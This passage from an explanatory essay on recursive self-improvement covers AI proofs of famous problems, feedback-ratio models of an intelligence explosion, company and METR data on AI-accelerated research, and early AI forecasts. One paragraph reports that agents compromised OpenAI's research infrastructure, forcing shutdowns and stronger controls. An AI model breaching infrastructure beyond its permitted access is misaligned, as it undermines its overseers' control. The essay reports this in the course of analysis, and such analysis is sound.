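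These checks test a model's memory of events, which is only a first step toward testing whether it can make discoveries. A leak would matter far more in Hassabis's test. A new edition of an old physics book may have a preface that mentions Einstein, and a few such pages among billions of words could give a model the idea it was supposed to find. The people questioning the model also know the answer and can easily steer the model toward it without meaning to.

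Failure would also be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1914 than companies use to train a modern model, and models trained on less text are generally less capable. If a model trained only on pre-1914 text doesn't discover relativity, it may just be a weak model. So far, we have learned little from such models about whether machines can make discoveries. An unsolved problem is a cleaner test because its solution can't have leaked into the training data.

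### The Riemann hypothesis

In autumn 2026 AI systems solved some very famous open problems. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns how prime numbers are spread among the other whole numbers. They seem to turn up at random, but mathematicians have a smooth formula that estimates how many there are up to any number x. The error in the estimate grows roughly like

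x^θ

where θ depends on a function that Riemann studied, the zeta function. More exactly, θ is the upper limit of the real parts of its "nontrivial" zeros, the complex numbers other than −2, −4, −6 and so on at which the function equals zero. Riemann's hypothesis puts all these zeros on the line where the real part is 1/2, so that θ is 1/2.

For most of the next 167 years, nobody could prove that θ was even slightly less than 1. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had done so. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) cites the resulting paper, which lowered the bound on θ to 7/8. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis (θ = 1/2), which he had found with the company's model Claude. In a count of the primes up to 10²⁴, ignoring smaller factors, an exponent of 7/8 allows an error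 of about 10²¹, while 1/2 allows about 10¹².

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that the proof proves exactly the right statement and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Two of those checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept a false argument.

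The proof relies heavily on earlier human work. Alpöge calls it a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found a new way to prove a version of Riemann's hypothesis for a simpler number system. Stepanov's argument uses the fact from school algebra that a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting repeated roots as often as they repeat. If one can build such a polynomial with a root at every point one wants to count, and each root repeats m times, then there are at most d/m such points, so the repetition strengthens the bound.

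Mathematicians normally use calculus to find repeated roots, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge had noticed that one of OpenAI's recent arguments was Stepanov's argument without the multiplicity. He guided Claude to a setting where they might recover the multiplicity with theta lifts, an existing technique that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would imitate a small amount of it. Claude proposed using a chain of about √X lifts to handle the primes up to X, and Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

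*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes the next steps in the proof. The chains, together with other tools from modern number theory, show that certain sums over primes stay small across long stretches of numbers. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would make those sums too big somewhere, so there can't be one. Any zero to the left would have a mirror image to the right, so there are none to the left either.

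Alpöge's timeline runs for about six weeks from October 6. He chose the approach and recognized the analogy that started it, but he writes that Claude far outpaced him near the end and that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics. In August Anthropic had reported that Claude tried to resolve the hypothesis alone and failed, though it found a smaller new result along the way.

Experts had expected a longer wait. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that the problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. In October, about five weeks before the proof, he guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The neuroscientist Tony Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof, though they are still working to understand it.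 Zador used a computer to sort the proof's steps into fields and compared the proof with four other formal proofs. Its steps were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, more than in any of the others, and 29% of the links between steps joined different fields. These figures are rough because he sorted the steps mainly by the names of files and results.

If Zador is right, much of what made the proof possible was inherited. François Chollet argued against seed AI by saying that most of what people can do lies outside any single brain. The mathematical literature used to train a language model covers all twelve fields, and hardly any mathematician knows them all well. The model could find connections that people had missed because no one person knew enough of the fields to see them.

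### Yang–Mills theory

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe forces inside the atom, and its predictions agree extremely well with experiments. But nobody had shown that the quantum version of the theory makes complete mathematical sense in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof for the "pure" theory, which leaves out particles of matter such as quarks.

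In a statement quoted by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), the company says that its models had a proof in ordinary mathematical language on September 9 and that the Lean version was finished on October 16. A committee of five physicists led by David Gross then compared the theorem as stated in Lean with the problem and accepted the result on November 10. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the Lean version is about a million lines long and that the ordinary-language proof is 1,147 pages, which the committee did not claim to understand fully.

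The proof builds on the work of Tadeusz Bałaban, who in the 1980s studied the theory on a grid of points and asked what happens as the grid becomes finer. Some quantities can then grow without limit. Bałaban controlled them by averaging over small blocks of the grid, then over larger ones, and tracking the errors at every stage. The physicist Edward Witten told The Economist that the only obvious obstacle to this program was its complexity, and that ten Bałabans would have finished it by the 1990s. The committee complained that the proof did not properly credit the human work behind it.

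Woit disputes whether the theorem counts as half of the prize problem, though the proof itself is still valid. The official problem asks for a proof that the theory exists and has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has some mass. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the rules exclude a weak form of existence unless the solver also proves further properties of the theory, and he argues that OpenAI's result is of this kind. The mass gap remains open, and Witten guesses that a proof is a long way off, because nobody has left a program for one as Bałaban did for existence.

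### An assumption that turned out to be false

Computer scientists rely on assumptions about how fast anyone can solve certain basic problems. One of these, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, concerns puzzles with n yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the choices. The task is to determine whether some combination of choices satisfies every condition. Trying all the combinations takes about 2ⁿ steps, so each extra choice doubles the work. Researchers have found faster methods, but in all of them the work still grows by some fixed percentage with each extra choice. The hypothesis is that nobody can bring this percentage arbitrarily close to zero.

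OpenAI's announcement of the Yang–Mills result also included a proof that the hypothesis is false. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* notes that hundreds of papers in fields from databases to computational biology had relied on it, and that faster methods for some of their problems may now be possible in theory. The puzzles themselves may still be hard, because the work needed to solve them can be enormous even if it grows more slowly than before.

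OpenAI published the model's output and asked outside experts, including the scientists who first proposed the hypothesis, to explain it. These experts are also responsible for crediting the human work the model drew on.

The proof is evidence against the claim that language models only transmit culture. Most experts believed the hypothesis, so a model that only passed on their beliefs would have repeated it. At least in mathematics, machines can add to human knowledge and sometimes correct it.

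### When each test takes time

Mathematics shares Go's main advantage, because a program can easily check whether it has succeeded. Lean can check a proof, just as the rules of Go determine who won. People took 167 years to answer Riemann's question because they lacked ideas and the time and breadth of knowledge to pursue them, not because they had to wait for experiments. If Witten is right about the ten Bałabans, the obstacle there was a shortage of people able and willing to do the work. A company can run as many copies of a model as its computers allow.

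Rodney Brooks argued for patience by citing examples of slow progress. His argument has become less convincing for problems that require no equipment, such as his example of whether P equals NP, than for his examples of gravitational waves and nuclear fusion. Better ideas might have produced the first gravitational-wave detector some years earlier, but people would still have had to build instruments several kilometers long and wait for black holes to collide.

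Medical researchers often need to know what happens to patients over many years. A trial to test whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years takes ten years, however clever the person or machine that designed it. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games had taken one day in the real world, playing them one after another would have taken more than 13,000 years. A thousand laboratories working in parallel could cut that to about 13 years, but they would need funding.

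A good simulation can sometimes replace real-world experiments, though people usually have to do experiments first to make it accurate. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins in minutes, learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over some fifty years. Where no such data exist, the part of the accumulated-knowledge argument about time still applies. A machine may need only a few months to learn everything people know about aging, but it would still lack the observations that nobody has yet had time to make.

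Yudkowsky groups AI research with mathematics. In a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* is less certain and says the skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. AI research involves a good deal of both, but a researcher who changes how a model learns can't prove that the change is an improvement. The researcher has to train a model and measure it to find out, which takes minutes for a tiny model and months for the largest ones.

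## Can AI improve AI without human researchers?

By late 2026, AI systems did much of the programming at the leading AI companies and ran many of their experiments. This sped up AI research, but people still chose what to work on and supplied most of the important ideas, and AI could not yet do the research alone. Whether AI could ever improve itself faster and faster depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible, which researchers can at least try to measure.

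### The feedback ratio

Suppose researchers improve an AI by one unit, and the better AI helps them find r more units that they would otherwise have missed. Those r units make r² more possible, and so on. As long as r is below 1, the total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

The dispute about runaway improvement is largely about whether the feedback ratio, r, can reach 1. This ratio is the size of each gain divided by the size of the gain before it. If r is 0.2, a first gain of one unit leads to a total gain of 1.25 units. The total is 2 units if r is 0.5 and 10 units if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

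The formula also suggests a way to estimate r, because r equals the share of progress that comes from feedback. When r is 0.2, for example, feedback supplies 0.25 of the 1.25 units, or a fifth of the total. So if AI's help accounts for a fifth of a company's progress, the company's feedback ratio is roughly 0.2. At a ratio of 1, progress would no longer depend on anything from outside the loop, including human researchers.

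This simple model treats r as constant, but r may fall as researchers use up the easy improvements, or rise as AI takes over more of the work. The model also leaves out the chips, electricity and data that researchers need in addition to a better AI. Finally, it measures improvement in units, but nobody has a very good unit for it.

The model also leaves out how long each loop takes. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this the "generation time" and examines it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If r is 2 and each loop takes a year, the yearly gains are 1, 2, 4 and 8 units, which is very fast but never infinite. If each loop instead took half as long as the one before, infinitely many loops would fit into two years. Ord shows that growth can approach infinity at a definite date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero, and that this is harder to achieve than recent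 economic models imply. He also describes a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time. Training a large model takes months, so even a feedback ratio well above 1 need not produce an explosion overnight.

### Hall's circle and Thorstad's falling returns

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist known for his work on nanotechnology, complained in *Engineering Utopia* (2008) that many stories of an overnight takeoff are circular. The AI in them quickly redesigns its own software, hardware and infrastructure, which is the work of whole industries. An AI that could outdo those industries would already be far beyond human ability, so the stories seem to start with the superhuman ability they are supposed to explain. Hall thought a young AI would do better to specialize in what it did best and buy everything else on the market, where products keep improving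 anyway.

Hall's objection is a good argument against an AI passing the human level in a weekend. It has less force against Yudkowsky's 2002 account of seed AI, in which programmers do nearly all the work until the AI can take over more of it. Such a gradual process can start without superhuman ability, but its feedback ratio must eventually reach 1. Hall's argument doesn't show that this can't happen.

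In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find as a field matures. His main figure comes from economists who found that keeping up the regular doubling of transistor density on computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so productivity per researcher fell by nearly 7% a year. If AI research follows the same pattern, each new improvement will take more work than the last.

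Thorstad adds that a process can only go as fast as its slowest essential part. If AI made nine tenths of a research project instantaneous but didn't speed up the last tenth, the project would go ten times faster, and it could go no faster until the last tenth sped up too. He also points out that better inputs often produce disappointing gains in ability. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly steady gains in performance.

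Defenders of the intelligence explosion accept that research yields diminishing returns, but they argue that the supply of researchers would grow, because companies can copy AI researchers and more efficient software lets the same computers run more copies. They therefore consider the history of chips a poor guide to AI, where the product does the research.

Thorstad's own figure gives this reply some support. While research effort on chips grew 18-fold, the number of transistors on a chip grew about a millionfold, so each doubling of effort went with almost five doublings of density. If denser chips had done the research, and twice the density had meant twice as much research, the supply of effort would have grown far faster than it needed to. The second assumption is weak, because a chip with twice as many transistors isn't twice as good at designing chips. Thorstad's evidence from chess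 and weather forecasting suggests that improvements in hardware usually bring much smaller improvements in performance.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to estimate how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. If AIs did all the research, a figure above 1 would mean that each doubling of efficiency took less time than the last. At 1.2, for example, each would take about 11% less time, while at 0.7 each would take about 35% more. Eth and Davidson thought the true figure was probably somewhat above 1, but their data were too uncertain to rule out a figure below 1.

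Their figure assumes that AIs have already replaced human researchers, so it measures something different from the feedback ratio observable today. Getting to that point might take some time. In an earlier model, summarized in a discussion of *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, Davidson estimated that AI would take about 2.9 years to go from being able to automate 20% of all mental work to 100%, with an 80% chance of it taking between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

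Copying AI researchers doesn't add computers for their experiments, though. A thousand copies sharing one cluster can't run a thousand times as many experiments, and each copy uses some of the computing power that the experiments need. Data may run short too. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can generate and check its own practice problems in mathematics and programming, where right answers are easy to recognize, but that other fields may need new methods that learn more from each example.

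Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, doubts that even unlimited copies would help much. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he argues that adding agents works well for solving more problems at once, but that for harder problems the gains often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He admits that there is little experimental data. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published the essay, mentions a possible counterexample in his introduction: many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

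### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

Until AI companies began to publish figures on their own research in 2026, both sides had to argue mainly from other industries. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the AI agents used by its research staff were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. Before June, the agents' total working time had been lower than the staff's. OpenAI said it now had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

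OpenAI also estimated how often its agents succeed, since hours worked don't measure quality. An AI classifier read records of the agents' work, judged how long each task would have taken a person and decided whether the agent had completed it. OpenAI excluded tasks with unclear outcomes. Success rates rose between January and July, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

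OpenAI's November report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), focused on tasks the agents completed without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied a lot by type of work. Some of the figures below come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

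| Kind of work | Share that agents completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communicating findings and decisions | 69% |
| Analyzing results | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

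OpenAI warned that part of the rise may reflect a change in which jobs researchers give the agents. The improvement would look larger than it is if researchers have learned which jobs the agents do well and assign more of those, and smaller if they now assign harder jobs of the same length.

Success rates are also too low for long projects. If failures are independent, an agent that succeeds at 46% of tasks would complete three in a row only about 10% of the time. People now prevent most of the damage from failures by checking results between tasks. They need to check carefully, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a long time to correct.

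People also still contribute most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked its researchers who had thought of the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, specialists in the first and largest stage of training credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of the same specialists said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that an idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on the later stages of training and on safety credited people with all the main ideas in both models.

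The researchers thought they were better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve a trial, though one of them had no confidence that this would last. A 2026 study by Kapoor and colleagues points to a similar weakness, since the papers that AI agents produced for it were rejected. Human papers are often rejected too, so this shows that the agents fell short of a professional standard, not that they had nothing to contribute.

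Even so, OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI asked 101 of them what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's people or 30% of its computing power. That they would give up a smaller share of computing power suggests it is harder to replace than people, as one would expect if a shortage of computers, rather than researchers, were beginning to limit progress.

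OpenAI's figures show much larger gains in activity than in results. From May to October, the agents' work per researcher rose 11-fold, from half an eight-hour workday to 5.7 workdays per calendar day. But on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI models, its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The research group Epoch AI puts the general trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year, so OpenAI's pace was only about 17% faster. Some of the agents' recent work may show up in later models. The rest of the difference is what one would expect from Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks.

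### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The strongest evidence of faster progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR studied Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work.

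METR relied heavily on a graph of Anthropic's models' scores over time on the company's own version of the Epoch index, including three recent models that Anthropic had not released. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR wrote, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that Anthropic had made "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year". Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

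The estimate depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative methods gave answers from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also said that the index may exaggerate progress in general because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

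*dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, plots the same scores in other ways. A single large jump when Anthropic introduced its bigger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits them well. Feedback would produce a lasting change in the rate, whereas a jump from a bigger model might never recur. METR's data rule out a jump with no change in the rate, but they don't show how much the jump and the faster growth each contributed.

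METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Other events, such as a wave of hiring or a research breakthrough, might have started the acceleration in late 2025, but Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that they don't account for how long it has lasted. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* mentions skeptics who noted that Anthropic's spending on computers was growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR's finding about training answers only part of that objection, because a company also needs computers to run experiments and agents.

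Anthropic's researchers reported far larger effects. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what staff had said about a previous model a few months earlier. METR gave these answers very little weight, since people had put little effort into them and faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster company. But the two figures can both be right. If just over half of the work that sets the company's pace became 12 times faster and the rest stayed the same, the company would move twice as fast.

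Outsiders cannot fully check the study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, but accepted that withholding them made METR's work harder to check. The reason is plausible, but the guess of 80% rests mostly on METR's judgment, and METR admits that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

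METR's figures don't include a feedback ratio, but we can estimate one very roughly from them. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI supplied 0.8 of every 2 units of current progress, or 40%, so r would be about 0.4. With the same guess of 80%, an acceleration of 1.3 gives a ratio of about 0.18 and an acceleration of 3 gives about 0.53. All three are well below 1. But the effect seems to have grown from very little to this level in about a year, so we can't use a fixed r to predict where it will stop.

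METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would prevent further progress within twelve months. But it had changed its mind about such limits several times during the study and wasn't confident of this conclusion.

Anthropic's safety policy had already set a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress in AI's abilities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning line. On November 9, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this later claim on what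 it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

### A steadier line at Google DeepMind

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress as of October, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and investment.

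The message changed within two months. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported. He may have been describing a real change since October, or using the term loosely for any help that AI gives researchers. The October finding is better evidence because it rests on measurements, but it covers only one point in a period of fast change.

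Three companies with broadly similar technology reported a doubled pace, a slightly faster one and no change. They measure progress in different ways and may have adopted agents at different times. Because their results differ so much, one company's curve is not a reliable guide to the speed of AI progress in general. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers together lies between the extremes and may be the safest single estimate.

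### Naam's estimate

In September 2026, before METR published its study, Naam argued on Smith's blog that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The loop sustains itself at a feedback ratio of 1, so his estimate implies a ratio of about 0.1 to 0.2 today. At that ratio, an initial improvement would grow by 11% to 25% and then stop.

Naam bases his estimate on a loop in which better AI produces more research and more research produces better AI. He argues that returns diminish at every step. If each of two steps passed on 40% of the gain, for instance, the whole loop would pass on only 16%. On this view, full automation alone would not be enough, because AIs that did all the research would face the same diminishing returns as people. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes the evidence Naam relied on: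 AI could automate only short pieces of research, faster progress needed exponentially more money and computing power, and there was as yet no sign of acceleration.

For the first of these points, Naam used OpenAI's data. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. The longest tasks at which they succeeded 80% of the time took a person about 15 minutes, whereas estimates based on standard tests put that length at about four hours for one of OpenAI's models of the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) repeated the comparison in November with newer figures. The test-based estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's agents could handle in practice and 41 times as long as those Google's agents could.

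Naam concedes that these comparisons aren't like for like. Test problems usually come with complete instructions and an automatic check, while a researcher's request may depend on months of shared work that the agent has no information about. A talented newcomer to OpenAI would also fail many of these tasks at first. The gap is therefore good evidence that high test scores don't show an AI can do research independently, but weaker evidence about how much AI adds when it works alongside people. An agent that fails half its tasks can still save a lot of time if the failures are easy to spot.

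The estimate of 5 to 10 has a similar problem. Smith called the argument cogent but noted that it necessarily rests on many assumptions. Small errors in them can compound because the strength of the loop is a product of several uncertain factors. If each of two steps passed on 60% of the gain instead of 40%, the ratio would be 0.36 and the loop would need less than a threefold increase in strength.

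Naam's evidence is also becoming outdated quickly. In September he could fairly write that progress had not accelerated, but METR has since found an acceleration, at least at Anthropic. METR's figures imply a ratio of about 0.4, twice the top of Naam's range, though the low end of METR's estimate is consistent with his range. If the ratio is rising, a measurement of today's loop is a poor guide to the loop in 2028. In seven months, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on tasks of two to four hours.

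The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI models to progress in AI research as they did in mathematics, where they could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He argues that both fields reward great persistence in collecting many easy gains. The comparison is reasonable for improvements that a program can test with little compute, such as faster code, but less convincing for new training methods, which require compute-intensive training runs.

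The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas side with Naam. They accept that AI progress has sped up, but find that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last, and they estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That would tend to lower the feedback ratio, while wider automation raises it. The 2026 figures show that the ratio is above zero and suggest that it is below 1, but nobody has measured it for long enough to say which effect will be stronger.

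### No single program rewrites itself

Yudkowsky imagined seed AI as a single program that would understand and rewrite its own source code. At the AI companies, many people and copies of an existing model work to build a new one by preparing data, writing training programs and running experiments. The existing model doesn't change. Most of its abilities come from billions of numbers set by training, which neither the model nor its makers can read as they would read ordinary code.

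None of this is seed AI by the stricter definition, which requires an AI to rewrite itself without human intervention. Naam notes that in Anthropic's figures from 2026, its models collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none of them entirely by themselves. The recursive self-improvement part of the definition does apply, provided that the system is the whole company, including its staff and computers. The company makes a better model, which then helps it make the next one. In *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, calls this kind of process "weak recursion", where a technology is a key input into its own production. It differs from Yudkowsky's weak self-improvement because the intelligence doing part of the work increases.

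Today's systems mostly fit the third epoch in Yudkowsky's scheme, in which an AI may do much of the work but progress depends on its programmers' creativity. The researcher who credited Codex with key insights may have seen an early sign of the fourth, in which the AI makes the same kind of improvements as its programmers, but less well. Lenat had to review Eurisko's results after every 12 hours of computing, and OpenAI's researchers still have to review what their agents produce.

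People can also interrupt the loop, because it runs through a company. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service used for training. It then paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. In August it further restricted Astra, its most capable model, and in the training OpenAI analyzed, the computing power that researchers used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

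## Have ambitious goals driven AI forward?

The founders of AI wanted to build machines with human-level intelligence, and defenders of seed AI argue that this ambition moved the field forward. History only partly supports this claim. The ambition gave researchers problems to work on and some useful tools, and it later led a few companies to spend heavily on general systems before others saw a reason to. But researchers pursued the goal for half a century without getting close, and progress became fast only once they had enough computing power and data.

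### Ten people and two months

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a grant application, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. In August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues asked for money to bring ten people together for two months the following summer. They started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted to find out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves.

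McCarthy and colleagues listed self-improvement fifth among seven topics and gave it three sentences. They thought a truly intelligent machine would probably do things best described as improving itself. People had already proposed some schemes for this, they wrote, and it could probably be studied in the abstract. So the central idea of seed AI was part of the field's plans four years before Good described an intelligence explosion in a 1959 report. McCarthy's group also expected intelligence to come first and self-improvement to follow from it, as Yudkowsky did later.

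The proposal promised "a significant advance" on one or more of the problems. That was far too much for two months, though much less than solving AI in one summer, which people sometimes say it promised. The proposers acknowledged that the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but they thought the bigger obstacle was that nobody could write programs that made full use of those computers. One of the four, Nathaniel Rochester, had helped design the IBM 701, which had about nine kilobytes of memory.

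Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) concluded in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that a sensible person in 1955 would have trusted the proposal more than any other estimate. Its writers included people who had built working computers and had a record of breaking hard problems into simple models. Computers were already doing mathematics that only highly skilled people could do, and nobody yet knew that reading an English sentence would be much harder for them. Armstrong and colleagues fault the proposal mainly for not admitting its uncertainty.

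Alan Turing made a similar mistake in 1950, when he estimated that sixty programmers could do the job in fifty years, or 3,000 person-years. Brooks estimated that by 2018 people had put at least a million person-years into AI research, and he thought they had hardly started.

### Forecasts with dates

The economist Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell, who both took part in the Dartmouth project, went further and gave a deadline. In a 1957 talk, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length, they predicted that within ten years computers would win the world chess championship, discover and prove an important theorem, and write music that critics admired. They also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

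Other pioneers made larger claims. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced many of these claims to their original sources.

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion within ten years | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer discovers and proves an important theorem within ten years | In 1996 a program solved the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that people had posed in the 1930s |
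| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do within twenty years | They could not in 1980 |
| Good, 1962 | An intelligence explosion in about 1978 | None occurred |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" within a generation | It was not solved by the 1990s |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years | None existed by 2004 |

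Some contemporaries objected at once. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, the mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully defining those words. Simon still defended his 1957 predictions in a 1998 email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He called them a highly successful exercise in futurology and said he would make them again for the same reasons. That assessment is generous, since the chess prediction took four times as long to come true as he had allowed.

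Minsky may never have made the most extravagant forecast of the period, which was attributed to him in a *Life* magazine article about a robot at Stanford. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The machine would then educate itself, reach the level of a genius within months and soon have incalculable powers. This is very close to seed AI, but Minsky vehemently denied saying it. The article misspells the robot's name and calls Turing "Ronald", and one of the robot's builders complained that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context.

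Muehlhauser argues that people exaggerate other forecasts too. When Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work, he also expected people to keep an economic advantage in face-to-face services and in handling rough surroundings. By 1977 McCarthy estimated that intelligent machines were five to 500 years away, and he said the field needed 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins first. The famous forecasters were more confident than most of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level machines within twenty years, but 42% thought they would take more than fifty.

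### What the broken promises cost

Unmet goals led to funding cuts in the late 1960s and early 1970s. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to, and the government cancelled all its funding for machine translation. Around 1973 DARPA, the US military's research agency, cut its spending on AI.

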